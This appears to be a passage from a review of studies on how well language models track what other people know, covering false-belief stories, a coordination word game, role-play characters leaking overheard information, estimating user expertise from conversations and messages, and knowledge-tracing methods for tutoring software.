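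The stories avoid words such as "see", "notice" and "believe", so a model cannot find the answer by keyword. It has to use the common knowledge that nobody can see into a closed can. Other stories involve locked phones, flaws in second-hand goods, and things that happen out of customers' sight. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators all judged sound.

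| Model | Is the person aware? | What will they do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Every question has two options, so guessing would score 50%, but GPT-4o scored only 15.3% on the last question. In roughly five out of six stories, it judged someone unreasonable for ignoring a fact they had no way of knowing, even though it almost always said they didn't know it when asked directly.

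Written reasoning did not reliably help. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her with it. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When told to think step by step, it gave the same answer, describing what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake without explaining how the neighbour could have learned of it.

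Reminding the models of their own earlier answer about what the person knew raised GPT-4o's score on predicting behaviour from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. Telling them to think step by step raised the scores only to 62.8% and 77.2%. So these models could usually draw the right conclusion when reminded of what the person knew. Even with the reminder, both models scored lower on the question about reasonableness, with 84.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 42.2% for GPT-4o.

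The gap may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the person is unaware in every story. A model that always denied awareness would score 100% in the first column. The tiny Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% there, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%, so some of the high scores probably reflect a tendency to answer "no". "Reasonable" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the purchase turned out well. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models and never got a score above 30%, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole result. Still, the question about what the person will do is better evidence, because it doesn't require judging what is reasonable.

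### When telling somebody costs half a point

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a game scored in points. The model reads who put which object into which container, and who was in the room at the time. It is then told that its teammate, B, will have to name what is in the bag. A correct answer earns the team one point. Before B answers, the model can either tell B what is in the bag, for a penalty of half a point, or pass without penalty.

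Suppose B put an apple in the bag and left, and somebody then replaced it with a ball. B will say "apple" and earn nothing, so telling B gains the team a net half point. If B was there when the ball went in, B will answer correctly anyway, and telling B wastes half a point. A model that always tells B, this game's version of over-explaining, does well in the first case and badly in the second.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act without written reasoning, the models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. A typical error was telling a teammate something the teammate already believed. On the tasks about other players' knowledge, the most recent models did about as well as the ten human players even without written reasoning, and the best models were nearly perfect with it.

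Ackerman then tested whether models that had at least partly succeeded without written reasoning could state the teammates' beliefs they had failed to act on. When asked directly what a teammate with a false belief thought was in the container, they were right 99.7% of the time. But when they had to choose between correcting a false belief and leaving a true one alone, they chose correctly only 64.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. Their score rose to 97.4% when the prompt listed what each player knew, so they understood the rules and the scoring.

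A habit of answering "no" cannot explain the 99.7%, because the answer is the name of an object. But that figure covers only false beliefs, and the model could reach it with a shortcut, such as naming the first object to go into the container. The gap between words and action is smaller in a closer comparison, where the models had to judge whether a teammate had missed a change. They were right 95.0% of the time in words and 89.3% in action.

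### A tailor and a surgeon choose a word

In these tests the model knows more than the other person, but *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) describes a coordination game in which each of two players may know something the other doesn't. Two copies of the same model play people with different professions, for example a tailor and a surgeon. Both see the same four words, in this case "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win only if they pick the same one without communicating. They need a Schelling point, an option that each player picks because they expect the other to find it obvious too.

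The obvious word depends on what the players know about each other, which the prompts state exactly. If each knows the other's profession, the intended answer is "stitches", which relates to both trades. If neither does, it is "bicycle", which relates to neither. In the most interesting condition, only the tailor knows who the other player is.

In that round, the tailor's prompt states that the other player is a surgeon, that the surgeon does not know who the tailor is, and that the surgeon knows the tailor has this advantage. Both should choose "scalpel", the most surgical word on the list, because the surgeon can expect the tailor to use what they know about the surgeon's profession. The surgeon has no reason to think of "fabric", the natural word for a tailor, and cannot see that "stitches" fits both professions. To choose "scalpel", the tailor has to set aside their own profession, which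 is in their prompt but unknown to the surgeon.

Weaker models often failed at this step. Rocca and colleagues quote one model's reasoning, which begins "The surgeon knows I'm a tailor and I know they're a surgeon" and ends with "fabric". In its opening claim, the model contradicts the prompt by treating a private fact as one that both players know.

Each of 14 models played 90 games, one for every combination of ten pairs of professions, three conditions and three styles of prompt, for a total of 1,260. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model in the group, reached the intended word in nearly every game in which at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, it struggled unless prompted to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and had between 1 and 31 billion parameters. They typically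 reached the intended word in 20% to 30% of games in which only one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, most succeeded in 10% to 30% of games with the most helpful prompt and almost none with the other two.

Two players choosing at random would both pick the intended word one time in sixteen. Two players who always chose the word for their own profession would never match, and choosing this way was the most common error when neither player knew the other's profession. Rocca and colleagues also found many games in which the models correctly described what both players knew but still failed to pick the same word.

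The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro needs some caution because the model also wrote the scenarios and judged the reasoning. Its judgment of which word is most typical of a surgeon therefore helped define the right answer. Each model also played against a copy of itself, which probably makes agreement easier than with a different partner.

No humans played, and it isn't obvious that people would choose "bicycle" when neither player knows the other's profession. "Stitches" is the only word on the list linked to two others, so it could stand out just as much as "bicycle". The asymmetric condition is more convincing because the argument for "scalpel" there follows from what each player knows.

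### Characters who repeat what they could not hear

Video games have begun to use language models to write their characters' dialogue. The game's software typically sends the model a description of the whole scene, including things the character cannot perceive. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, gives the example of a character who speaks no Spanish and overhears two mechanics say, in Spanish, that there is a mirror in the warehouse. The model understands the sentence. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character should be unable to answer, but many models have the character mention the mirror.

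A character could also mention the warehouse by luck, so Zhang needed a way to subtract guesses. Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In version A of one scene, Alex says out of the character's hearing that the glove is in the church. In version B, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell. Zhang scores each reply for whether it names the object or place from its own version (the target) and whether it names one from the other version (the foil):

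$$D = I(\text{target}) - I(\text{foil})$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the reply names such a thing and 0 otherwise. Net use of the hidden fact is the average of $D$ over many replies, in percentage points. In this scene, the character played by Qwen3.5-9B claimed to have heard about the glove in version A and about the broom in version B, so $D$ was 1 both times and net use was 100 points. A character who guessed "the church" in both versions would score 1 and then −1, for an average of 0. A character who admitted to having heard nothing would also average 0.

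Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 points for English speech that the scene description marked as inaudible. No model scored below 45 in either case. In a separate prompt, Zhang asked the models out of character whether the character could hear and understand the speech. Ten models answered correctly in at least 87% of the language scenes, and nine did so in at least 87% of the hearing scenes. Net use was no lower in the language scenes where a model had answered correctly, at 68 points. One character says "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying", and then adds that it was something about the parking lot.

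The companion's question partly encourages this, since answering "What did they say?" requires the content. Net use was 82 points with that question, but it was still 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said, and 50 when the companion asked what to do next. In a second set of scenes with invented characters, the leak extended to actions the character could not see (61 points) and private messages the character could not read (72 points). It also affected decisions. When four of the models had to choose one of two places to search, moving the hidden fact from one place to the other shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points.

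Zhang calls this a curse of knowledge, but a model may also be following the habits of fiction writers, who routinely translate foreign speech for the reader. To test this, Zhang had the models write the character's line as the author of the scene. The leak was 76 and 81 points for the two kinds of speech, close to the 82 and 87 points when the models played the character, which fits that explanation. Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered the leak by only about 20 points, so if this is a storytelling habit, a plain instruction does not override it.

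The proprietary models did much better. In each of the four main conditions, leakage was at most 1 point for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, 5.4 points for Claude Opus 5.5, and 9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a character could hear and understand the speech, these models had the character pass on its content about 99% of the time, so their low leakage did not come from making characters say nothing.

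Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, with a leak of 26 points when the scene description only listed the languages the character spoke and 36 points when it stated directly that the character had not understood. Zhang had run the proprietary models at their lowest available reasoning settings. With high reasoning effort, Sonnet's 26-point leak fell to 3 points, and its characters still passed on everything they were entitled to know.

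More reasoning reduced leaks much less in the open-weight models. In the seven that Zhang tested this way, it barely changed the leak of foreign speech and lowered the leak of unheard speech by 8.5 points, with one model accounting for nearly all of that drop. Size alone doesn't explain the difference from the proprietary models, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked 71 and 78 points.

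### The same boundary in a different format

Gemma-4-31B leaked unheard speech at 51 points in one of Zhang's two main sets of scenes and at no more than 4 in the other, although the character was equally unable to hear in both. The prompts for the two sets differed in their general instructions, the description of the character, the layout of the scene data and the wording of the question. Zhang took the prompts that had worked well and swapped in these features from the other set.

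None of the four changes affected what the character could hear. Changing only the layout still raised Gemma-4-31B's leak from 0 to 62 points, and changing only the description of the character raised Qwen3.8-27B's from 9 to 68. With all four changes together, Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point.

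This resembles the altered false-belief stories, where small edits exposed failures that did not appear in the standard versions. Those edits changed the right answer, though, while here it stayed the same, so the models were reacting to something that should not have mattered. A score near zero in one format is therefore weak evidence about another. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always separated private from shared knowledge in the asymmetric word game.

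Zhang tested Sonnet at high effort only in the original format, so it isn't known whether the improvement from more reasoning would hold in other formats. The scenes were also short, with one hidden fact each. The four models that passed every version might fail in a longer scene with several characters, where they would have more knowledge to keep separate.

### Producing a belief on purpose

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) reverses the usual false-belief test. The model must arrange events so that somebody comes to hold a specified belief. It can move people between rooms, and objects between rooms and containers. The people know only what they have observed.

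In one task, the goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and the laptop to be in reception, while Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception. If the laptop moves while Olivia is still watching, she will know where it went. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or require one person to hold a belief about another person's belief.

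GPT-5 completed about 80% of the 600 tasks, including about 80% of the 440 that involved a false belief. The human participants completed about 55% of those 440. GPT-5 and the humans did equally well on the tasks with only true beliefs. No other model outperformed the humans.

Slater and colleagues also turned each task into an ordinary story with questions about who believed what. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly. For the false-belief tasks, this allows a direct comparison between stating what someone believes and acting on it.

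| Model | Answered every question | Brought the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |

Three of the four models were much better at answering questions about beliefs than at acting to bring beliefs about. Some of that difference comes from planning, because a model must produce one belief without spoiling another, which is hard even for someone who knows exactly what everyone believes. GPT-5 showed no such gap, but its answers did not reliably predict its actions. It failed the questions on 102 tasks but still brought about the beliefs on 74 of them.

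GPT-5 did well here but predicted people's behaviour correctly in only 64% of Gu and colleagues' stories. A likely reason is that the goals here are themselves beliefs, so the prompt mentions them explicitly, whereas nothing in the story about Mary suggests that her knowledge matters. The large effect of Gu and colleagues' reminders supports this explanation, though nobody seems to have tested it on GPT-5. If this explanation is right, an ordinary conversation is more like the story about Mary, because people who ask about lymphoma rarely mention what they don't know.

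The comparison with people is rough. The 40 participants were online workers who had passed two practice tasks, and only one of them attempted each task. They dragged pictures of people and objects around a screen, because a pilot of a text version like the models' had produced unexpectedly poor results.

Slater and colleagues also report that GPT-5 was more sensitive to context than the participants were. They set the same tasks in a hospital, a hotel, a military base, a government building and a wedding reception. GPT-5's success rate typically varied by about 5 percentage points between these settings, and the participants' by about 1. On the false-belief tasks alone, GPT-5's rate varied by about 4 points and the participants' by about 2. Each setting had only 88 false-belief tasks, so chance alone could move a success rate of 80% by about 4 points. The finding is plausible given how strongly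 format affected Zhang's results, but these differences do not establish it.

### Who supplies the other person's knowledge

All of these tests measure whether a model can set aside its own information about the mould, the ball or the Spanish sentence and act in a way that fits someone who lacks it. Anyone who explains a subject to a beginner needs this ability. The best proprietary models of 2026 have it to a considerable degree, at least when the prompt makes clear whose knowledge matters.

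Like the false-belief stories, these tests do not measure whether a model can find out what a particular person knows, because the prompt largely determines what that person knows. Zhang's scenes include a note that the character cannot hear, and Rocca and colleagues' prompts state who knows whose profession. Gu and colleagues' stories require an inference, but the same inference would apply to every shopper.

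The remedy that worked best in Zhang's study relies on the game's accurate record of what each character has perceived. Before the model saw a scene, software removed everything the character could not perceive and left what the character could still observe, such as the fact that somebody had spoken in Japanese. The average leak fell from 61 points to zero, and the characters still passed on what they were entitled to know. Even with a similar record of a patient's knowledge, a chatbot could not simply remove what the patient doesn't know, because that is what it has to explain.

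## Estimating people's knowledge from what they have written

A chatbot can estimate what its user has read and understood only from the user's messages and, sometimes, older documents by the same person. Researchers can test how well a model can do this by giving it a real person's words and checking its estimate of what that person knows. Few have done so, and most of the models they tested did poorly.

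### What a single question gives away

A model often has to estimate a user's knowledge from a single question. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, gave GPT-4o exam questions as if users had typed them. The model had to place the user on a five-level scale from novice to expert, or answer "unknown". It often gave different answers over five runs on the same question. It answered "unknown" 83% of the time for a set of school science questions and 28% of the time for a harder set.

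Cao and Huang also checked the estimates against the levels they had assigned to simulated users. Picking one of the five levels at random would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4o was right 16% of the time on the harder set and 20% on the other, while the much newer DeepSeek V4-Pro was right 20% and 22% of the time.

No model could have done much better, because the researchers assigned the levels independently of the wording. As in the lymphoma case, a novice and an expert "asked" a question in the same words. The best answer was therefore "unknown", and GPT-4o's low accuracy matters less than the fact that it named a level for 72% of the harder questions.

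### A shopping game with a knowledge test

A whole conversation should reveal more about what a person knows than a single question does. In *RecQuest*, Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2026) collected 515 conversations between online participants and a shopping chatbot, each about bicycles, laptops, digital cameras, running shoes or smartwatches. Participants first described themselves as novices, intermediates or experts. They then judged 30 factual statements about the product on a scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false", with "I don't know" in the middle. ChatGPT drafted the statements and human experts checked them.

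Participants then played a game, which began with a story about somebody's needs that did not name any product features. In one story, a volunteer photographs distant, moving birds at a nature reserve where the trails are often too uneven for a tripod. One camera in a collection of 50 was the hidden target, and participants had about 15 minutes to find it by talking to the chatbot, with a £1 bonus if they succeeded. People who know cameras can translate the story into a request for a long zoom, fast autofocus and image stabilisation, while others may have to describe the situation instead.

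Kostric and colleagues used the test scores as ground truth. They labelled participants at or below the 20th percentile as novices, those at or above the 80th as experts, and everyone else as intermediate. An "expert" therefore knew more than most other participants but was not necessarily a serious photographer.

GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B then estimated each participant's level from the conversation, using three kinds of prompt. In the first, the model read the whole conversation and gave one estimate. In the second, it revised its estimate after each message and could raise it but never lower it. In the third, it first listed the technical phrases the participant had introduced, then based its estimate on them. Each prompt had one version with three solved examples and one without. The researchers also trained two smaller models on 310 labelled conversations and kept 205 for testing.

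| Method | Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with examples | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.305 | 0.378 | 0.296 | 0.363 |
| Whole conversation | Llama 3.3 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.354 | 0.357 |
| Message by message | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.359 | 0.349 | 0.332 | 0.347 |
| Message by message | Llama 3.3 | 0.364 | 0.490 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Phrases first | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.339 | 0.417 | 0.321 | 0.379 |
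| Phrases first | Llama 3.3 | 0.417 | 0.213 | 0.382 | 0.154 |
| Training on 310 conversations | Llama 3 8B | 0.519 | – | 0.286 | – |
| Training on 310 conversations | ModernBERT | 0.524 | – | 0.353 | – |
| Always "intermediate" (calculated) | none | 0.60 | – | 0.25 | – |
| Random, in the right proportions (calculated) | none | 0.44 | – | 0.33 | – |

The last two rows are baselines that assume the percentile cuts put 20% of people in each outer group and 60% in the middle. Calling everyone intermediate would then be right 60% of the time, more often than any of the models. Tied test scores could make the middle group smaller, but even if it held only half the participants, the trained models would beat this constant guess by just two percentage points. ModernBERT's predictions were close to the constant guess because they were heavily skewed towards "intermediate".

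The best result on macro-F1, a measure that always guessing the same answer cannot inflate, was 0.382, compared with 0.33 for random guessing in the right proportions. This was the best of twelve prompted results on 205 conversations, so the gap could easily be luck. Adding three examples to the same set-up cut its score to 0.154, so the method was not stable.

Kostric and colleagues call the results initial evidence that the task is feasible, and note that Llama's errors were mostly off by only one level. But any error about an intermediate is off by one level, and intermediates are the largest group. The table gives little reason to think that these models' estimates would be useful, though newer and larger models might do better. No human judges read the same conversations, so it is unclear whether the models missed clues that a good salesperson would have caught or the conversations contained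 few clues.

### Experts also write more

The conversations seem to have contained little evidence of who was an expert. Experts and novices both mentioned about 4.9 specific product attributes, such as disc brakes, per hundred words. Experts mentioned more attributes per conversation, an average of 9.0 compared with 6.8 for novices, but they also wrote more. They sent about 10.7 messages of 17.3 words each, or roughly 185 words, while novices sent 9.9 messages of 14.0 words, or roughly 138.

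This rough calculation from group averages suggests that the count mostly measures how much people type. The share of mentions that were attributes rather than intended uses (such as "for daily rides to work") depends less on length, and it barely differed, at 62.6% for experts and 59.8% for novices. In a conversation with fourteen mentions, that is a difference of less than half a mention.

People write at length for many reasons besides knowing the subject. Kostric and colleagues name verbosity, communication style, language proficiency and personality as confounds, which can cause the same differences in text as knowledge does. For example, a talkative beginner can mention more features than a professional who types in fragments. The study's participants all had English as a first or primary language. Fluency would vary much more among chatbot users in general, and an engineer writing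 in a third language could look like a novice.

Vocabulary has similar problems. The words most typical of experts included "autofocus" and "lens" for cameras, and "brake", "motor" and "range" for bicycles. Novices more often used words like "good", "comfort" and "recommend". But the novices' list for cameras also included "bird", which came from the story. Other words came from the chatbot. It typically asked questions such as whether weight or range mattered more, so a novice who answered "range" could be repeating an expert's word they hadn't known before. To address this, one prompt told the models to count only phrases the participant had introduced. It produced the best macro-F1 for both models, but only by a little.

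### What style does predict

Style is a much better guide to a person's general ability. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used 10,511 essays written at age eleven by British children born in a single week of 1958. Each child wrote about 250 words on the theme "Imagine you are 25". Wolfram used an OpenAI language model to convert each essay into a list of numbers and added several hundred measures of vocabulary, readability, sentiment and error rates. Algorithms trained on data from some of the children then predicted the test results of others.

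These short essays predicted the children's cognitive ability about as accurately as their teachers' assessments did. Together, the essays, teachers' assessments and genetic data explained about 70% of the variation in cognitive ability.

This result is far better than *RecQuest*'s, probably in part because the training set was larger. But what is being predicted also matters. Apart from the language model's numbers, the features that the algorithms selected most consistently were two measures of how varied the child's vocabulary was. Vocabulary would be a confound in a study of camera knowledge, but here it is part of what the researcher wants to measure. A child's spelling and vocabulary are related to general ability, but they are weak evidence of whether the child knows how a battery works. So a chatbot may be able to estimate a user's rough level of education from a few paragraphs and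 still be unable to identify which concepts to explain.

An older study is closer to the lymphoma patient's case. In *Using natural language processing and machine learning to classify health literacy*, Balyan, Crossley and colleagues (2019) analysed 283,216 messages that 6,941 people with diabetes had sent to their doctors. They wanted to identify patients with limited health literacy, meaning a limited ability to understand and act on basic health information. They calculated 185 features of the text and trained several standard algorithms, none of them a large language model, on patients' survey answers.

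The resulting scores had C-statistics between 0.61 and 0.74, meaning that the better versions, given one patient with limited literacy and one with adequate literacy, ranked the two correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That could help a clinic decide whom to offer extra support, but the accuracy is modest given an average of about 40 messages per patient.

Doctors also find it hard to judge patients' health literacy, even though they meet the patients. In *A cross-sectional analysis of health literacy*, family doctors sorted their patients into three levels of health literacy, and their ratings matched the patients' own in 38% of cases. The doctors' ratings were lower in 39% of cases and higher in 23%. This is the opposite of the overprediction that Tullis and Feder describe among teachers, although the patients may have overrated themselves. The 38% agreement is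 not directly comparable with a C-statistic, and in both studies the ground truth was patients' own reports of their literacy.

### Mistaking a group for a level of knowledge

The patients whom Balyan and colleagues' method classified as having limited literacy were older and more likely to belong to an ethnic minority. They also had worse blood sugar control and took their medication less reliably. Earlier research had found the same patterns among people with limited health literacy, so the classifications may reflect real differences in literacy. But the method relied on word choice and grammar, so it could also have misclassified patients who understood well but wrote in a dialect or a second language. The link with health outcomes does not rule this out, since health also varies between social groups for other reasons.

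Large language models guess which groups their users belong to. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used 14,000 scripted conversations with three small open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In each conversation, a simulated user introduced themselves and then made six requests about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some stereotypically associated with a particular age, gender, race or social class. The researchers then asked the models about the user and trained simple classifiers to predict the user's apparent group from the models' internal activity.

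All three models used the stereotypes to infer users' groups, especially their gender and race, sometimes even when the user had said otherwise. In one conversation, a user said he was a man and later asked about clothing design, and Gemma treated him as a woman. The researchers could largely correct this by adjusting the model's internal activity towards the identity the user had stated.

Neplenbroek and colleagues did not test guesses about expertise, but stereotyped guesses about identity could distort them. If a model infers from a hobby that the user is a woman, and its training text associates women with less technical knowledge, it may explain too much about a laptop to someone who repairs them. Earlier research cited by Neplenbroek and colleagues found that a model gave longer and more detailed answers to users it took to be men than to those it took to be women. This is consistent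 with the concern, though a longer answer does not necessarily assume more or less knowledge. A stated job title could also mislead a model that keeps relying on it when the user's own words suggest a different level of knowledge.

### Self-ratings against test scores

*RecQuest* is unusual in having both a self-rating and a test score for every participant. The two agreed only weakly, and many people who called themselves intermediates or experts did badly on the test. When Kostric and colleagues grouped participants by test score, experts found the hidden product more often than novices (40.4% vs. 35.9%). When they grouped participants by self-rating, novices found it more often than experts (44.4% vs. 36.4%).

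The researchers take this as compelling evidence of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate it, and as a reason to trust the test. The comparison is weaker than that, because a fifth of 515 people is about 103, and a gap of 4.5 points between groups that small could easily arise by chance. The eight-point gap between the self-rated groups is somewhat more striking but also inconclusive. Success also depended heavily on the product, ranging from 29% for cameras to 68% for bicycles, and the chatbot knew the target and shaped its explanations accordingly. A better reason to prefer the test is that it measures knowledge, and the self-ratings were barely related to it.

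People may judge their own knowledge more accurately when the question is narrower. In *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2023), eleven computer scientists rated their familiarity with 956 terms from paper abstracts in other fields, such as chemistry and philosophy. Each then tried to define five terms they had rated as familiar and five they had rated as unfamiliar, without looking anything up. Whether they could define a term matched their rating 81% of the time. When it did not, they had usually worked out a definition from the abstract.

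This check covered only 110 ratings, and people can define a term without fully understanding it. But the contrast with *RecQuest* makes sense. People asked whether they are experts on cameras may compare themselves with others, whose knowledge is hard to see, whereas they can check whether they know what an ionic liquid is by trying to define it.

### Seven years of Slack messages

Years of someone's writing might help a model more than a single short shopping conversation. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) obtained 27,188 messages that 43 people had posted on one company's Slack, a workplace chat service, between 2017 and 2024. Seven models extracted skills and technical terms from the messages and classified each one as known, maybe known or unknown to each person. The researchers averaged these estimates over the channels each person belonged to. Then 27 of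 the 43 people rated their own knowledge of the extracted terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the models' estimates.

Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest, with an average error of 21.1 points, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 22.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were off by 26.7 and 28.0 points. The three OpenAI models, GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o, were off by about 33 points.

Watanabe and Ishimaru conclude that the models can approximate people's knowledge meaningfully, but they do not report a baseline. The error of a constant guess would depend on how the self-ratings were distributed. If they were spread evenly from 0 to 100, answering 50 every time would be off by 25 points on average, which is better than five of the seven models. If they were spread evenly from 40 to 100, answering 70 every time would be off by 15 points on average, which is better than all seven. A constant guess would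 do badly only if most ratings lay near the extremes. The terms came from channels that the person had taken part in, so a cluster of fairly high ratings seems more likely.

The ranking of the models is also hard to interpret. The prompt defined "unknown" as insufficient evidence of knowledge, which is different from evidence that the person lacks it. Suppose an engineer mentions a database once. A cautious model would choose "unknown". If that counts as zero on the 100-point scale, the model is off by 80 points when the engineer knows the database well. Some of the gap between the Gemini and OpenAI models may therefore reflect how each handles weak evidence.

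The number of messages per person ranged from 3 to 10,819. Gemini 2.5 Flash made relatively large errors about people with very few messages, but beyond that low level, more messages did not systematically improve its accuracy, even for people who had written ten times as much. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that many messages are acknowledgements, small talk or scheduling, which reveal little about what someone knows, and that people know plenty of things they never mention at work.

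Participants here rated their knowledge of individual terms, so their ratings may be more trustworthy than the broad labels in *RecQuest*. But nobody tested the participants, so some of each model's apparent error could come from people misjudging their own knowledge. The method also leaves out anything that never came up in the logs, which is where an explainer most needs help.

### Which terms one reader knows

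Guo and colleagues' ratings allow a more demanding test because every reader rated the same terms. All eleven readers were computer scientists, but they agreed unanimously on only 19% of the terms and split about evenly on another 15%. A model given only the information that its reader is a computer scientist must therefore misjudge many individual readers.

Given five of a reader's own publications and asked to predict which terms the reader would not know, GPT-4 flagged nearly every term. It caught 98.7% of the unfamiliar terms, but fewer than half of the terms it flagged were actually unfamiliar. Its F1 score was 0.64, the same as a program that flagged every term would get if 47% of the terms were unfamiliar. A system that defined the terms GPT-4 flagged would give the reader a definition of almost every technical term on the page.

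Wu, Wang and Guo (2025), in *Explain Less, Understand More*, got much better results from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by training a separate version for each reader. They varied the training data.

| Source of the estimate | F1 on unfamiliar terms |
|---|---|
| The reader's own publications | 0.55 |
| A tenth of the reader's training ratings (about 58 terms) | 0.64 |
| Ratings by the other ten readers | 0.65 |
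| The most similar reader's ratings, copied | 0.72 |
| The reader's publications and about 58 ratings | 0.77 |
| All the reader's training ratings (about 580 terms) | 0.78 |

The reader's own ratings improved the predictions by 13 points more than the same number of ratings from other people. This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn something about a person that it could not learn from their group. Some of the advantage may come from learning how readily each reader admits to not knowing a term, which would improve the predictions without revealing anything about particular concepts. Copying the ratings of the most similar colleague also gave about half the advantage. There were only eleven readers, all from one discipline, so the exact sizes of these gaps mean little.

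The publications, the only part of this evidence that the reader had written for other purposes, produced the worst result in the table when used alone. A paper shows some of what its author knows about its subject, but rarely whether a computer scientist, for example, also knows some chemistry. Combined with 58 ratings, however, the publications were almost as useful as ten times as many ratings alone. They apparently helped only when the model also had some direct evidence of what the reader did and didn't know. Few people would rate 58 terms before asking a chatbot a question, but tutoring software routinely records that many answers from a student.

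## Predicting a student's next answer

Tutoring software collects hundreds of answers from each student, which allows a cleaner check on estimates of what the student knows than asking students to rate their own knowledge or giving them a single test. A program uses the answers so far to estimate what the student knows and predict their chance of getting the next question right. The student's next answer then tests that prediction. One answer is weak evidence, since a student with a 70% chance of success still fails three times in ten. Over thousands of answers, though, poor estimates produce poor predictions.

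Researchers have worked on this task, called knowledge tracing, for about thirty years, so a language model has to compete with specialised programs as well as trivial baselines.

### Mastery, slips and guesses

Corbett and Anderson introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing in the mid-1990s. It treats a skill, such as adding fractions, as something a student either has or has not mastered, and it tracks the probability $p$ that they have. Each skill has four parameters, which *StudentSim* (2026) lists as prior, learn, slip and guess. The prior is the value of $p$ before the first question. The learning rate $t$ is the chance that a student who hasn't mastered the skill masters it while working on one question. The slip rate $s$ is the chance that a student who has mastered the skill gets a question wrong, and the guess rate $g$ is the chance that a student who hasn't mastered it gets a question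 right.

The chance of a right answer is then

$$P(\text{right}) = p(1-s) + (1-p)g$$

and once the student has answered, Bayes' rule gives the new estimate of mastery:

$$p_{\text{right}} = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)g} \qquad p_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)(1-g)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.4, the slip rate 0.1 and the guess rate 0.2. The student has a 48% chance of answering correctly. A right answer raises the estimate of mastery to 0.36/0.48 = 0.75, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.04/0.52, or about 0.08.

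The student may also have learned something from the attempt, so the model adds a learning step:

$$p_{\text{next}} = p_{\text{answer}} + (1 - p_{\text{answer}})\,t$$

Here $p_{\text{answer}}$ is whichever of the two updated values applies. With a learning rate of 0.1, 0.75 becomes 0.78 and 0.08 becomes 0.17. The predicted chance of success on the next question is 74% after a right answer or 32% after a wrong one. For a student who starts very low, the learning step can raise the estimate by more than a wrong answer lowers it. For example, a student at 0.05 who answers wrong ends up at 0.11.

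Slips and guesses also limit how well any method can predict. With these numbers, a tutor who knew for certain which students had mastered the skill would still mispredict 10% of the answers from those who had and 20% from those who hadn't.

Deep knowledge tracing, which Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces these formulas with a neural network that learns from many students' records how an estimate should change. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a typical version in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*. The network reads one answer at a time, as a code for the skill and whether the student was right. After each answer it updates 128 numbers, its memory of the student, and uses them to compute a chance of success on every skill in the dataset. Training adjusts the network to reduce the error between the chance it computed for the next question's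 skill and the student's result on that question. All the skills share one memory, so a mistake with fractions can lower the estimate for ratios, whereas the basic Bayesian version keeps every skill separate. Karbasi (2026), in *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the links such a network learns between skills look more like prerequisites than general associations. The drawback is that nobody can read the 128 numbers as a description of what the student knows.

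Later designs add information about the questions or let the network pick out the most relevant past answers. But Mohammadi, Berahmand and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaRe-KT* that most of these designs apply patterns learned from all students to one student's record, which works badly when that record is short. Their own system also looks up what other students did in similar situations.

### Prompted models against specialised ones

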